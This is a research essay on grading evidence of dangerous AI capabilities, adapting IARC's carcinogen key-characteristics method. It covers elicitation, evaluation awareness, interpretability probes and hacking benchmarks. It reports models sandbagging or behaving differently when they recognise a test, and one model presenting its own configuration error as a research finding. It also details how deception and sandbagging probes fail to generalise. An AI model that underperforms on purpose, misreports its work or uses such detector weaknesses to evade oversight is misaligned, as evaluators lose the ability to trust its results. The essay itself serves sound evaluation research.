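A panel can judge elicitation only if the testers say what they did. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, along with the elicitation used for it. The members have not settled which kinds of elicitation evaluators should prioritise when time and money are short.

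The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to experiment with instructions and settings, but not on the questions they will use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation. Without this separation, evaluators can fit their instructions to the quirks of particular questions and get a score that is too high. Evaluators should also report how much reasoning the model could do, how many attempts it had, and whether its safeguards were on.

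Safeguards complicated independent tests of Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. Fable 5 never received the flagged prompts, because the system either refused them or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so a tester who looked only at the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

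The filters covered the subjects that matter for many dangerous capabilities. A low score obtained with the filters on would be inadequate evidence about what Fable 5 can do, but it could still be useful evidence about the risk from the product as released.

### Measurements of evaluation awareness

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen one from real use. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

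Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and tested 12 models. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination of up to five questions from a list of 20. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

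These measurements have their own elicitation problems. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 labelled transcripts as tests at least 89% of the time when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind them. Which model had written the replies in the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

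Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested, and a model that hides its other abilities might also hide its ability to spot tests.

Testers can also look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but these give only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, and warns that models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a way to study this. Researchers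 train a model to add type hints, which label kinds of data, to its code when it thinks it is being tested, then look for cases where it adds them without mentioning a test.

Probes don't depend on what the model writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished evaluation prompts from real-use prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models distinguish the two kinds of prompt better. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it.

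It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that a model's behaviour changes little when its output mentions being tested, and Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. However, Abdelnabi and Salem changed safety-related behaviour by steering the internal representation of being tested, although the size and direction of the effect differed between models. A model's written comments about a test may be a poor guide to how the test affects it.

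Much of this research concerns how safely models behave, and its results may not carry over to how well they perform. Spotting a test can make a model behave better, which undermines a test of behaviour, but a model still has to be able to hack to pass a hacking test honestly. Low scores are the greater concern for capability verdicts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and describes automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

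If a model could recognise a test, its genuine successes should still count, but its failures should count as evidence that the model lacks the capability only after a separate check for sandbagging. Internal evidence could provide that check. Grading every such result inadequate would be too strict. Three leading models gave some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined an average "test" score above 0.83 out of 1, so that rule would exclude a lot of ordinary evidence.

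### Did Mythos Preview make a leap in hacking?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on each ability separately.

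The evidence on exploitation was fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The models had looked similar partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, which left little room for a difference to show.

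By the criteria above, this is sufficient proxy evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit flaws at the level of the harder benchmarks. There was also some direct evidence from "Cooling Tower", one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model failed all ten, although a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten about a third of the time.

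The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability. Epoch AI instead counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in model credits, and a bigger search would have found more flaws even with an older model. This is confounding in IARC's sense, because spending rose along with access to the new model.

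The maintainers of curl, a widely audited code library, offered a harder test. Other AI tools had reportedly already scanned their code, and Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. Curl may also have had few serious flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

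The evidence that Mythos Preview finds flaws its predecessors would miss is therefore limited. But a capability threshold usually concerns what a model can do, not how much better it is than the last one. Any serious flaws Mythos Preview found in well-defended software count towards that threshold, however much the search cost. The panel would mainly need to know which flaws the model found by itself and how much people guided it.

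Benchmark evidence can also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 Epoch AI described ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities in a browser component, as one of the new unsaturated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on it. The test can still show that a model reaches that level, but not how far the model exceeds it. METR has a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that could speed up AI research as getting harder to measure.

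### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They were also close on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores, with 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

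The two measures gave different results in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. Those two were roughly tied on benchmarks, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. With so few tasks, one or two could account for much of the gap. Even so, a panel with only the index would have had no reason to expect the gap.

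Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models for benchmarks, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In October, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark with fixed answers could easily miss an error of judgement like that.

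Suppose the capability in question is doing Epoch's work, unaided, to the standard of an employee. The benchmarks are strong proxy evidence of general ability, but the direct tests show that the models fall short on these tasks. The tasks came from one employer, so the results aren't enough to suggest that the models lack such a capability across research work in general. The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

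The employee standard may also be wrong for judging a dangerous capability. Epoch would reject or revise work that met 65% of its requirements, but a skilled attacker might accept a similarly incomplete plan and fix the rest. If the threshold concerns how much a model helps such a person, the panel needs an uplift study, because a model could fail to finish the job by itself and still meet the threshold.

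## Drawing up key characteristics for a dangerous capability

A panel has to decide what to look for inside a model before it can use internal evidence. A large model contains so many patterns that researchers could probably find one to support almost any verdict. IARC faced a similar problem with mechanistic evidence, because some chemicals have thousands of studies of their effects on the body. Its Working Groups use the ten key characteristics to decide which effects to search for.

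### The ten characteristics

IARC had no list of key characteristics when it updated its reviews of the more than 100 agents then in Group 1. Smith, Guyton and colleagues (2015), in *Key Characteristics of Carcinogens as a Basis for Organizing Data on Mechanisms*, report that there was no widely accepted method for organising the mechanistic studies, although many of the carcinogens had properties in common. In 2012 IARC held two workshops in Lyon to identify those properties. Experts at the first workshop listed 24 end-points, or measurable biological effects, each with several subcategories. This was too many to be practical, so experts at the second workshop merged the end-points into ten key characteristics.

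| Characteristic | What it means | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is electrophilic, or becomes so in the body | It seeks electrons, and so binds to DNA or proteins | Fragments of the chemical attached to DNA |
| 2. Is genotoxic | It damages DNA or causes mutations | Broken DNA strands |
| 3. Alters DNA repair or causes genomic instability | Cells copy or mend their DNA less accurately | Weaker repair of broken strands |
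| 4. Induces epigenetic alterations | Gene activity changes, but the DNA sequence does not | Changes in chemical tags on DNA |
| 5. Induces oxidative stress | Reactive oxygen builds up faster than cells can clear it | Oxidative damage to DNA or fats |
| 6. Induces chronic inflammation | Tissue stays inflamed for a long time | Raised white blood cell counts |
| 7. Is immunosuppressive | The immune system removes fewer abnormal cells | Poorly functioning immune cells |
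| 8. Modulates receptor-mediated effects | It interferes with hormones and similar signals | Activation of the oestrogen receptor |
| 9. Causes immortalization | Cells keep dividing past their normal limit | Cells that no longer age |
| 10. Alters cell proliferation, cell death or nutrient supply | Cells multiply faster, survive longer or get more nutrients | Faster cell division, new blood vessels |

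The experts worked only from established human carcinogens. Vincent Cogliano, one of Smith's co-authors, explained at a June 2023 hearing of California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) that they had wanted to exclude any agent whose carcinogenicity was in doubt. This gave them reliable positive examples but no negative ones. The list therefore describes what carcinogens often have in common, which isn't necessarily what sets them apart from other substances.

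### Characteristics and causal pathways

A key characteristic is a single question about an agent, such as whether it damages DNA. Smith and colleagues stress that the characteristics are neither mechanisms nor "adverse outcome pathways". A pathway is a hypothesis about a whole sequence of causes. For example, an enzyme might turn a chemical into an electrophile, which binds to DNA. The cell then repairs the damage wrongly, and the resulting mutation helps to start a tumour. To support the pathway, researchers need evidence for each step and for the links between steps.

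Full pathways are hard to establish. Ivan Rusyn, a toxicologist who has served on several Working Groups, told the OEHHA hearing that after more than ten years of work, regulators were comfortable using pathway-based tests for only two kinds of harm, skin allergies and damage to the developing nervous system. He also said that toxicologists tend to think the mechanism they study is the most important one. A fixed list helps control this bias because a Working Group has to search for evidence on all ten characteristics.

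The AI counterpart of a pathway would be a complete account of how a model turns a program's source code into a working exploit. Even without that account, a panel can ask a narrower question, such as whether the model's activations track which parts of a program an attacker can influence.

### How Working Groups have used the list

Working Groups began using the characteristics in 2015. In *Ten years of using key characteristics of human carcinogens*, Rusyn and Wright (2024) analysed the 73 agents that IARC evaluated using the characteristics in 19 Monographs up to 2022. Rusyn had presented the main patterns at the OEHHA hearing.

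The groups graded the evidence "strong" for an average of only 1.3 of the ten characteristics per agent. They reached no conclusion for 67% of the possible combinations of agent and characteristic, and there were no data for most characteristics of most agents.

Mechanistic evidence raised the classification of nine of the 73 agents, usually from Group 3 to 2B or from 2B to 2A. All nine had strong evidence of genotoxicity, but such evidence led to a higher classification less than half the time. Strong evidence of oxidative stress did not have a comparable influence. Working Groups therefore gave the characteristics very different weights in practice, although the published list treats them alike.

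Rusyn also found that agents in Groups 1 and 2A had more strong characteristics than those in 2B. This supports the list less than it first appears to, because mechanistic evidence helped to decide some of the classifications, which makes the comparison partly circular. Researchers also find more characteristics in the agents they study most. *Key characteristics of 86 agents known to cause cancer in humans* (Krewski et al., 2019) covered agents that were already in Group 1, and Cogliano recalled an average of five or six characteristics for such agents. Kathryn Guyton, a former IARC scientist and another of Smith's co-authors, told the hearing that benzene has eight, partly because it is so well studied. But one of the newer Group 1 agents, a dietary exposure that is very hard to study mechanistically, had no strong characteristics.

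Simply counting characteristics would be misleading for AI models too. Hundreds of researchers can examine a model with public weights, so they will probably find more characteristics in it than in a closed model with the same abilities.

### Which effects are relevant

A result can fit a key characteristic and still reveal little about cancer. In July 2023, 29 scientists from eight countries met in Lyon to discuss how Working Groups should interpret the end-points associated with these characteristics. According to their advice in IARC's *Key Characteristics-associated End-points for Evaluating Mechanistic Evidence of Carcinogenic Hazards* (2025), an end-point's relevance depends on how specific it is, how well it explains the biological process behind the characteristic, whether researchers have linked it to cancer, and whether the change lasts.

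For the first characteristic, being electrophilic, IARC's report treats binding to DNA as highly relevant and binding only to proteins as weak evidence. For example, isoeugenol, which can cause skin allergies, forms electrophiles that react with thiols, chemical groups that are abundant in proteins but absent from DNA. Tests of whether isoeugenol damages DNA have been mostly negative, and the report concludes that its electrophilic behaviour is not relevant to whether it could cause cancer.

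Some reactive chemicals may never reach their target. The body can turn polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds found in soot, into electrophiles called K-region epoxides. These are barely carcinogenic, most likely because the body breaks them down before they can react with DNA.

Internal evidence about an AI model can be irrelevant for a similar reason, because a model may not use everything its activations contain. A panel should therefore give more weight to a marker that affects the model's output on the dangerous task than to one that is only present in the activations.

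### The objection that harmless agents have them too

Critics argue that the characteristics are too common to identify carcinogens. *The breadth of the ten key characteristics of human carcinogens*, a 2021 critique, predicts that tens of thousands of chemicals and medicines now on sale would test positive for at least one, given the high doses toxicologists use. At the OEHHA hearing, Jessica Ryman-Rasmussen of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical companies, gave everyday examples of the characteristics: acne involves chronic inflammation, exercise causes oxidative stress, and wounds heal through cell proliferation.

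A long list can produce this problem. Suppose each of ten independent markers appears in 10% of harmless agents. About 65% of harmless agents (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would then have at least one marker.

Becker and colleagues (2017) tested the objection in *How well can carcinogenicity be predicted by high throughput "characteristics of carcinogens" mechanistic data?* They used chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had classified as either posing or not posing a cancer hazard. For each chemical, they took results from ToxCast and Tox21, programmes that run large numbers of chemicals through automated laboratory tests. IARC had already assigned many of these tests to seven of the ten characteristics. Becker and colleagues then used statistical analysis and machine learning to see whether the results could separate the two sets of chemicals. Neither single characteristics nor combinations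 of them did better than chance, with or without an adjustment for the burst of positive results that often occurs when a dose is close to killing the cells.

The chemical industry had an interest in this result. Ryman-Rasmussen said that the American Chemistry Council had funded the study and that Rick Becker worked there. The consulting firm Exponent (2017) announced that two of its scientists, Mary Ko Manibusan and James Bus, were co-authors. These ties are a reason to check the methods carefully, but they don't make the result wrong. Rusyn, who defends the key characteristics, disclosed that his laboratory had also received money from the American Chemistry Council.

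Rusyn accepted that ToxCast data can't predict cancer by themselves, but replied that Working Groups don't use them that way. He knew of no group that had graded a characteristic as strong on ToxCast data alone, and he thought the tests were really relevant to only three or four of the ten characteristics. Smith (2025) likewise writes in *The key characteristics concept* that most new test methods do not directly measure the characteristics. Becker and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against using automated screening to identify carcinogens, but much weaker evidence against expert judgements based on all the mechanistic studies.

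There are also replies to the complaint that the characteristics are too common. The rules already call for caution about oxidative stress. Guyton told the hearing that, even if several kinds of experiment showed oxidative damage to DNA, she would want to know whether mutations followed. Smith writes that the characteristics are not a checklist, and that a certain number of strong results does not make a substance a carcinogen. Toxicologists have drawn up similar lists for other kinds of harm, such as damage to the liver or heart. Some characteristics appear on more than one list, and Smith suggests that context can distinguish their roles. Oxidative stress, for example, may play a different role in cancer than in nerve damage.

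None of these replies shows that the key characteristics, as Working Groups judge them, separate carcinogens from harmless agents. Rusyn said that the characteristics were only ever meant to organise evidence for experts to weigh, not to predict cancer. That is a fair defence of using the list to search the literature. But strong evidence of key characteristics can also raise an agent's classification, so it matters how often harmless agents would produce the same evidence.

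### How much a marker is worth

The value of a marker depends on how often it appears in models with the capability and how often it appears in models without it. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that, before anyone looks inside a model, a panel thinks there is a 30% chance it has the capability. Researchers then find a marker in it that appears in 90% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would be capable, and 270 of those would have the marker. Of the 700 incapable models, 420 would have it. So 690 models would have the marker, and 270 of them, or about 39%, would be capable.

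If only 5% of incapable models had the marker, it would appear in 35 of the 700. Of the 305 models with the marker, 270 (about 89%) would be capable.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is a marker's frequency in capable models divided by its frequency in incapable ones. It is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for one marker and 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 for the other. The panel multiplies its starting odds, 3 to 7, by this ratio. Both markers appear in 90% of capable models, so a study of capable models alone could not distinguish them.

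| Marker | In capable models | In incapable models | Probability of capability if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in both | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Common only in capable models | 90% | 5% | 89% | 4% |
| Uncommon, and very rare in incapable models | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |

The last row shows that a marker can be valuable even if most capable models lack it. Finding it raises the probability from 30% to 93%, but failing to find it lowers the probability only to 23%. The figures for a missing marker assume that the researchers would have found it if it were present.

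A panel that follows IARC's table doesn't need to calculate a probability. The calculation is more useful earlier, for deciding which markers to include on the list.

### Reference models

To estimate these frequencies, researchers need reference models, some known to have the capability and some known to lack it. There should be sufficient direct behavioural evidence that the capable ones have it. OpenAI's Astra would qualify for the Critical level of hacking ability.

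Proving that a substance never causes cancer is nearly impossible, but it should be easier to identify models that lack a dangerous capability. For a hacking threshold, testers can use as examples models that fail tasks much easier than the threshold requires, even after strong elicitation and with safeguards off.

But very weak models make poor comparisons. A small model from 2023 differs from Astra in size, training and almost every skill, so thousands of internal patterns would differ between them, most of them unrelated to hacking. Toxicologists learned more by comparing similar chemicals. IARC's 2025 report describes work from the 1970s that identified structural differences between polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons that cause cancer and others that don't.

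For AI, four kinds of close comparison would help:

- **The same model at different stages of training.** Researchers could examine saved copies from before and after the model gained the capability.
- **Models with similar general skills.** One might be good at both programming and exploiting flaws, while another is good only at programming.
- **Models with different training data.** A developer could train two similar models, leaving material about exploits out of one of them.
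- **Capable models trained to fail.** Researchers could teach a capable model to do badly on hacking tests, then check whether the marker is still there.

The last comparison matters most for sandbagging. If a marker disappears when a model is trained to fail a test, the marker would add little to the evidence from the failed test. If it remains, it could help a panel recognise a capability that the model's behaviour doesn't show.

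Researchers would also need to examine many incapable models. If they examined ten and found the marker in none, its true frequency among incapable models could still be as high as about 26%, because at that frequency all ten would lack the marker about 5% of the time. A marker that common would raise the panel's 30% only to about 60%, well short of 89%. Ruling out a frequency above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 models without the marker. The models would also have to be reasonably independent, because ten versions of one model provide much less evidence than ten models from different developers.

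Reference models may also be mislabelled. If a model labelled incapable was actually sandbagging, a good marker would seem to give a false alarm. Researchers should recheck the behaviour of any supposedly incapable model that shows several markers before they discard the markers.

### Candidates for hacking ability

The six candidate characteristics below are for the capability of finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and working out how to exploit them. Both the characteristics and the guesses about how common each would be in models without the capability are proposals. Each characteristic describes something inside a model but does not specify a method for finding it.

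| Proposed characteristic | What researchers would look for | Likely in incapable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of flawed from repaired code | Activations differ between a function and its corrected version, in code the model has not seen before | Yes, in models that review code |
| Tracking of attacker-controlled data | Activations carry information about which values an outsider can influence, through several steps of a program | Yes, in models that fix bugs |
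| Prediction of program state | Activations show what the computer's memory would contain if the program ran | Yes, in strong programming models |
| Sensitivity to defences | Activations distinguish the protections on a system, and changing this information changes the method of attack | Less likely |
| Link from flaw to exploit | Replacing the internal representation of one flaw with that of another changes the exploit to match | Less likely |
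| Record of progress in an attack | During a long task, activations carry information about which machines the model has reached | Yes, in models that do other long tasks |

The ability to tell flawed code from repaired code would be a bit like oxidative stress, because a model probably needs it to find new flaws, but a harmless code reviewer needs it too. The link from flaw to exploit is the best candidate for the role that genotoxicity has played in IARC's upgrades, because it is closest to the harmful act. If evidence from reference models contradicts this guess, the link should lose its special weight.

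A marker also has to indicate the right level of ability, since a model might link flaws to exploits only for simple programs. Researchers should check whether the marker gets stronger as the ability of the reference models increases. In a similar study of cancer from 1964, Peter Brookes and Philip Lawley compared how strongly a series of hydrocarbons bound to different molecules in mouse skin. According to IARC, binding to DNA correlated with how carcinogenic the hydrocarbons were, but binding to RNA or protein did not.

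### Testing the list on new models

Researchers who choose markers because they separate models with the capability from models without it in one set should test those markers on another set. Otherwise they will keep some markers that worked only by chance. The people who look for the markers should not know which models have the capability.

Researchers could also test the markers on new releases by recording a model's markers before anyone sees its behavioural test results, then checking whether the markers predicted them. Smith considers it unclear whether IARC's characteristics can be used for prediction, since the experts designed them for reviewing existing studies. The scientists at the 2023 workshop concluded that Working Groups should consider whether an end-point measured in people has predicted later cancers, but recognised that such evidence isn't always available. AI researchers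 could often find out within weeks whether a marker had predicted a model's test results.

These tests should also measure how often the markers occur together. Suppose a model has six markers, each found in 90% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones. If the markers are independent within each set of models, finding all six raises the probability that the model is capable from 30% to about 83%. If all six reflect general programming skill and always appear together, finding them raises it only to 39%, the same as finding one. Rusyn found statistically significant associations for only 3 of the 45 possible pairs of IARC's characteristics, although sparse data may have hidden others. Three of the AI candidates are likely to be common in any good programming model, so they would probably overlap much more. Until researchers have measured that overlap, a panel should count those three as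 one marker.

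## Grading an interpretability finding

Suppose researchers check a new model for the proposed characteristics of hacking ability and conclude that it has the most telling one, a link from software flaws to exploits. The panel must then decide whether the evidence for this is strong, limited or inadequate. IARC's tests of consistency, coherence and suppression work fairly well for AI. Suppression should carry more weight than IARC's rules give it, because blocking a mechanism is the most direct way to find out whether a model uses what researchers have found in it.

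The closest precedent is *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which proposes auditing interpretability claims and grading them from A to E. It also describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation gives explicit evidence for each item on a checklist. This procedure keeps IARC's three grades because the result has to go into IARC's table.

### What the finding claims

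Research on a model's internals can support three different claims.

- **The information is present.** Researchers can read it from the activations.
- **The model uses it.** Changing the information changes what the model does.
- **The model needs it.** Without it, the model does much worse at the dangerous task.

Researchers don't always word their conclusions to match their methods. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers and argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

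The panel should write down the claim before it sees the results, and grade only a claim that the method can support. If a study used only a probe but concludes that the model "relies on" some information, the panel should instead grade the claim that the information is present.

Anyone grading a finding should also ask for the results the researchers left out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that existing work often reports carefully selected examples or capabilities on which a method performs well. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) adds three checks for any study: whether the claims fit the evidence, whether someone else can reproduce the results, and whether they hold outside the original setting.

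### Probes

A successful probe supports only the claim that information is present, and only for data like the data it was trained on.

Models sometimes have the right answer in their activations but give the wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a probe on the model's final layer still identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

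*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap more directly, using a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers broke the probe down into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by how much each mattered to the probe and once by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to it. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that mattered to both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

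A failed probe also doesn't show that a part of the model is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the model's state that corresponded to the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

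Probes need at least two controls before anyone tests whether the model uses the information they detect. One is a control task, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends among other precautions. Researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well as the real ones, the original probe's success may come from its own learning rather than from anything the model represents.

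The other control is a classifier that sees only the text. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained classifiers to detect lies by four language models. Given only the question and the reply, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Full access to the activations added 0.21 for the model whose lies were hardest to detect from text, but only 0.08 for the easiest. A panel should credit internal evidence only with this improvement, since the panel could have got the rest from behaviour.

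### How well probes transfer

The activation probes in that experiment were trained on one kind of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.67 on other kinds.

The probes did worst in a setting that looks a lot like sandbagging, where a user expressed a harmful purpose and the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. They scored 0.49 on one model and 0.47 on another, no better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which this setting did not include. Adding more of the original kind of training data usually made transfer slightly worse.

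Yoo and Skapars (2026) got similar results in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets.

| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, when asked to confirm it | 0.874 | 0.950 |
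| Insider trading, in a report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the activations contained information that separated deceptive replies from honest ones, but the first probe had learned the wrong pattern. Yoo and Skapars raised its score on sandbagging to 0.832 by restricting it to about 14 directions in the activations, but they needed labelled examples of sandbagging to choose those directions. When a language model chose the directions without those examples, the score rose only to 0.662.

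A model that sandbags in a real evaluation will probably have learned to do so in training, without being told to, which makes *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) especially relevant. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something, such as their ability at maths, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew what they were hiding. Three detectors that did not read this reasoning, two of them probes, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. On the trained-in lies, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had used the same reasoning to select their examples, which favoured the language model.

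Detectors that don't use probes have the same problem. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to say whether they had lied. The models reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on and 0.70 to 0.75 on others. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested a sandbagging detector that worked from text. The detector had learned to recognise which model was writing, so it caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same one.

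Some probes do transfer well. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a probe to detect harmful requests. It scored above 0.999 on requests that came from different sources and were disguised with tricks absent from its training data.

The labels probably explain part of the difference. People can usually agree on whether a request is harmful. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to validate a detector of strategic deception, because labelling them requires knowing what a model believes and intends. They give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, which may be trying to mislead her or may just have learned to associate the name with wrong answers.

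This problem is worse for probes for sandbagging than for probes for hacking ability. Researchers can check whether code has a flaw by exploiting it, without deciding what the model intended. A panel might therefore reasonably trust a good probe for code flaws more than a sandbagging probe with the same score.

### Why three probes can count as one

Suppose a team uses one dataset to train probes at three layers of a model, and all three probes indicate that the model can recognise code flaws. These results count as roughly one piece of evidence, because any problem with the dataset affects all three.

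The DeepMind team nearly had this problem. In an early version of their data, some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. Any probe trained on that data could have done well by detecting question marks. A second and third probe would have learned the same shortcut, so their agreement would have shown only that the shortcut was easy to find.

Averaging *n* equally reliable measurements whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ is as informative as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.9, an illustrative figure, three probes would be as informative as 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07, independent probes.

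Changing the type of probe may not help much either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) added probes built on sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary classifiers. This did not consistently improve on combining the ordinary classifiers alone.

IARC counts two animal experiments in one species as independent if researchers carried them out at different times, in different laboratories or under different protocols. For probes, the most important difference is in the data. A second dataset should come from another source, and ideally the shortcut the probe is most likely to have learned should fail on it. If the flawed programs in the first set were longer than the repaired ones, the flawed ones should be shorter in the second.

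### Sparse autoencoders

A positive result from a sparse autoencoder is a feature active on a recognisable kind of text, such as code with a memory error. This doesn't show whether the model uses the feature or whether the feature depends on training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined the second question in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it, then having the same model use that description to predict which words had activated it.

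In many settings, the features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones. A random network can't do anything useful, but different words still produce different activations in it, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, but not the randomised ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts.

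When researchers are judging whether a model can hack, a feature labelled "memory error" may mislead them by responding only to a few words that are common in discussions of memory errors. As a control, they can train an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model and see whether a similar feature appears. They should also test the feature on code that has memory errors but contains none of those words.

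In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoders but not the language models. The partly randomised autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features were. They matched the fully trained ones at making targeted changes to a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

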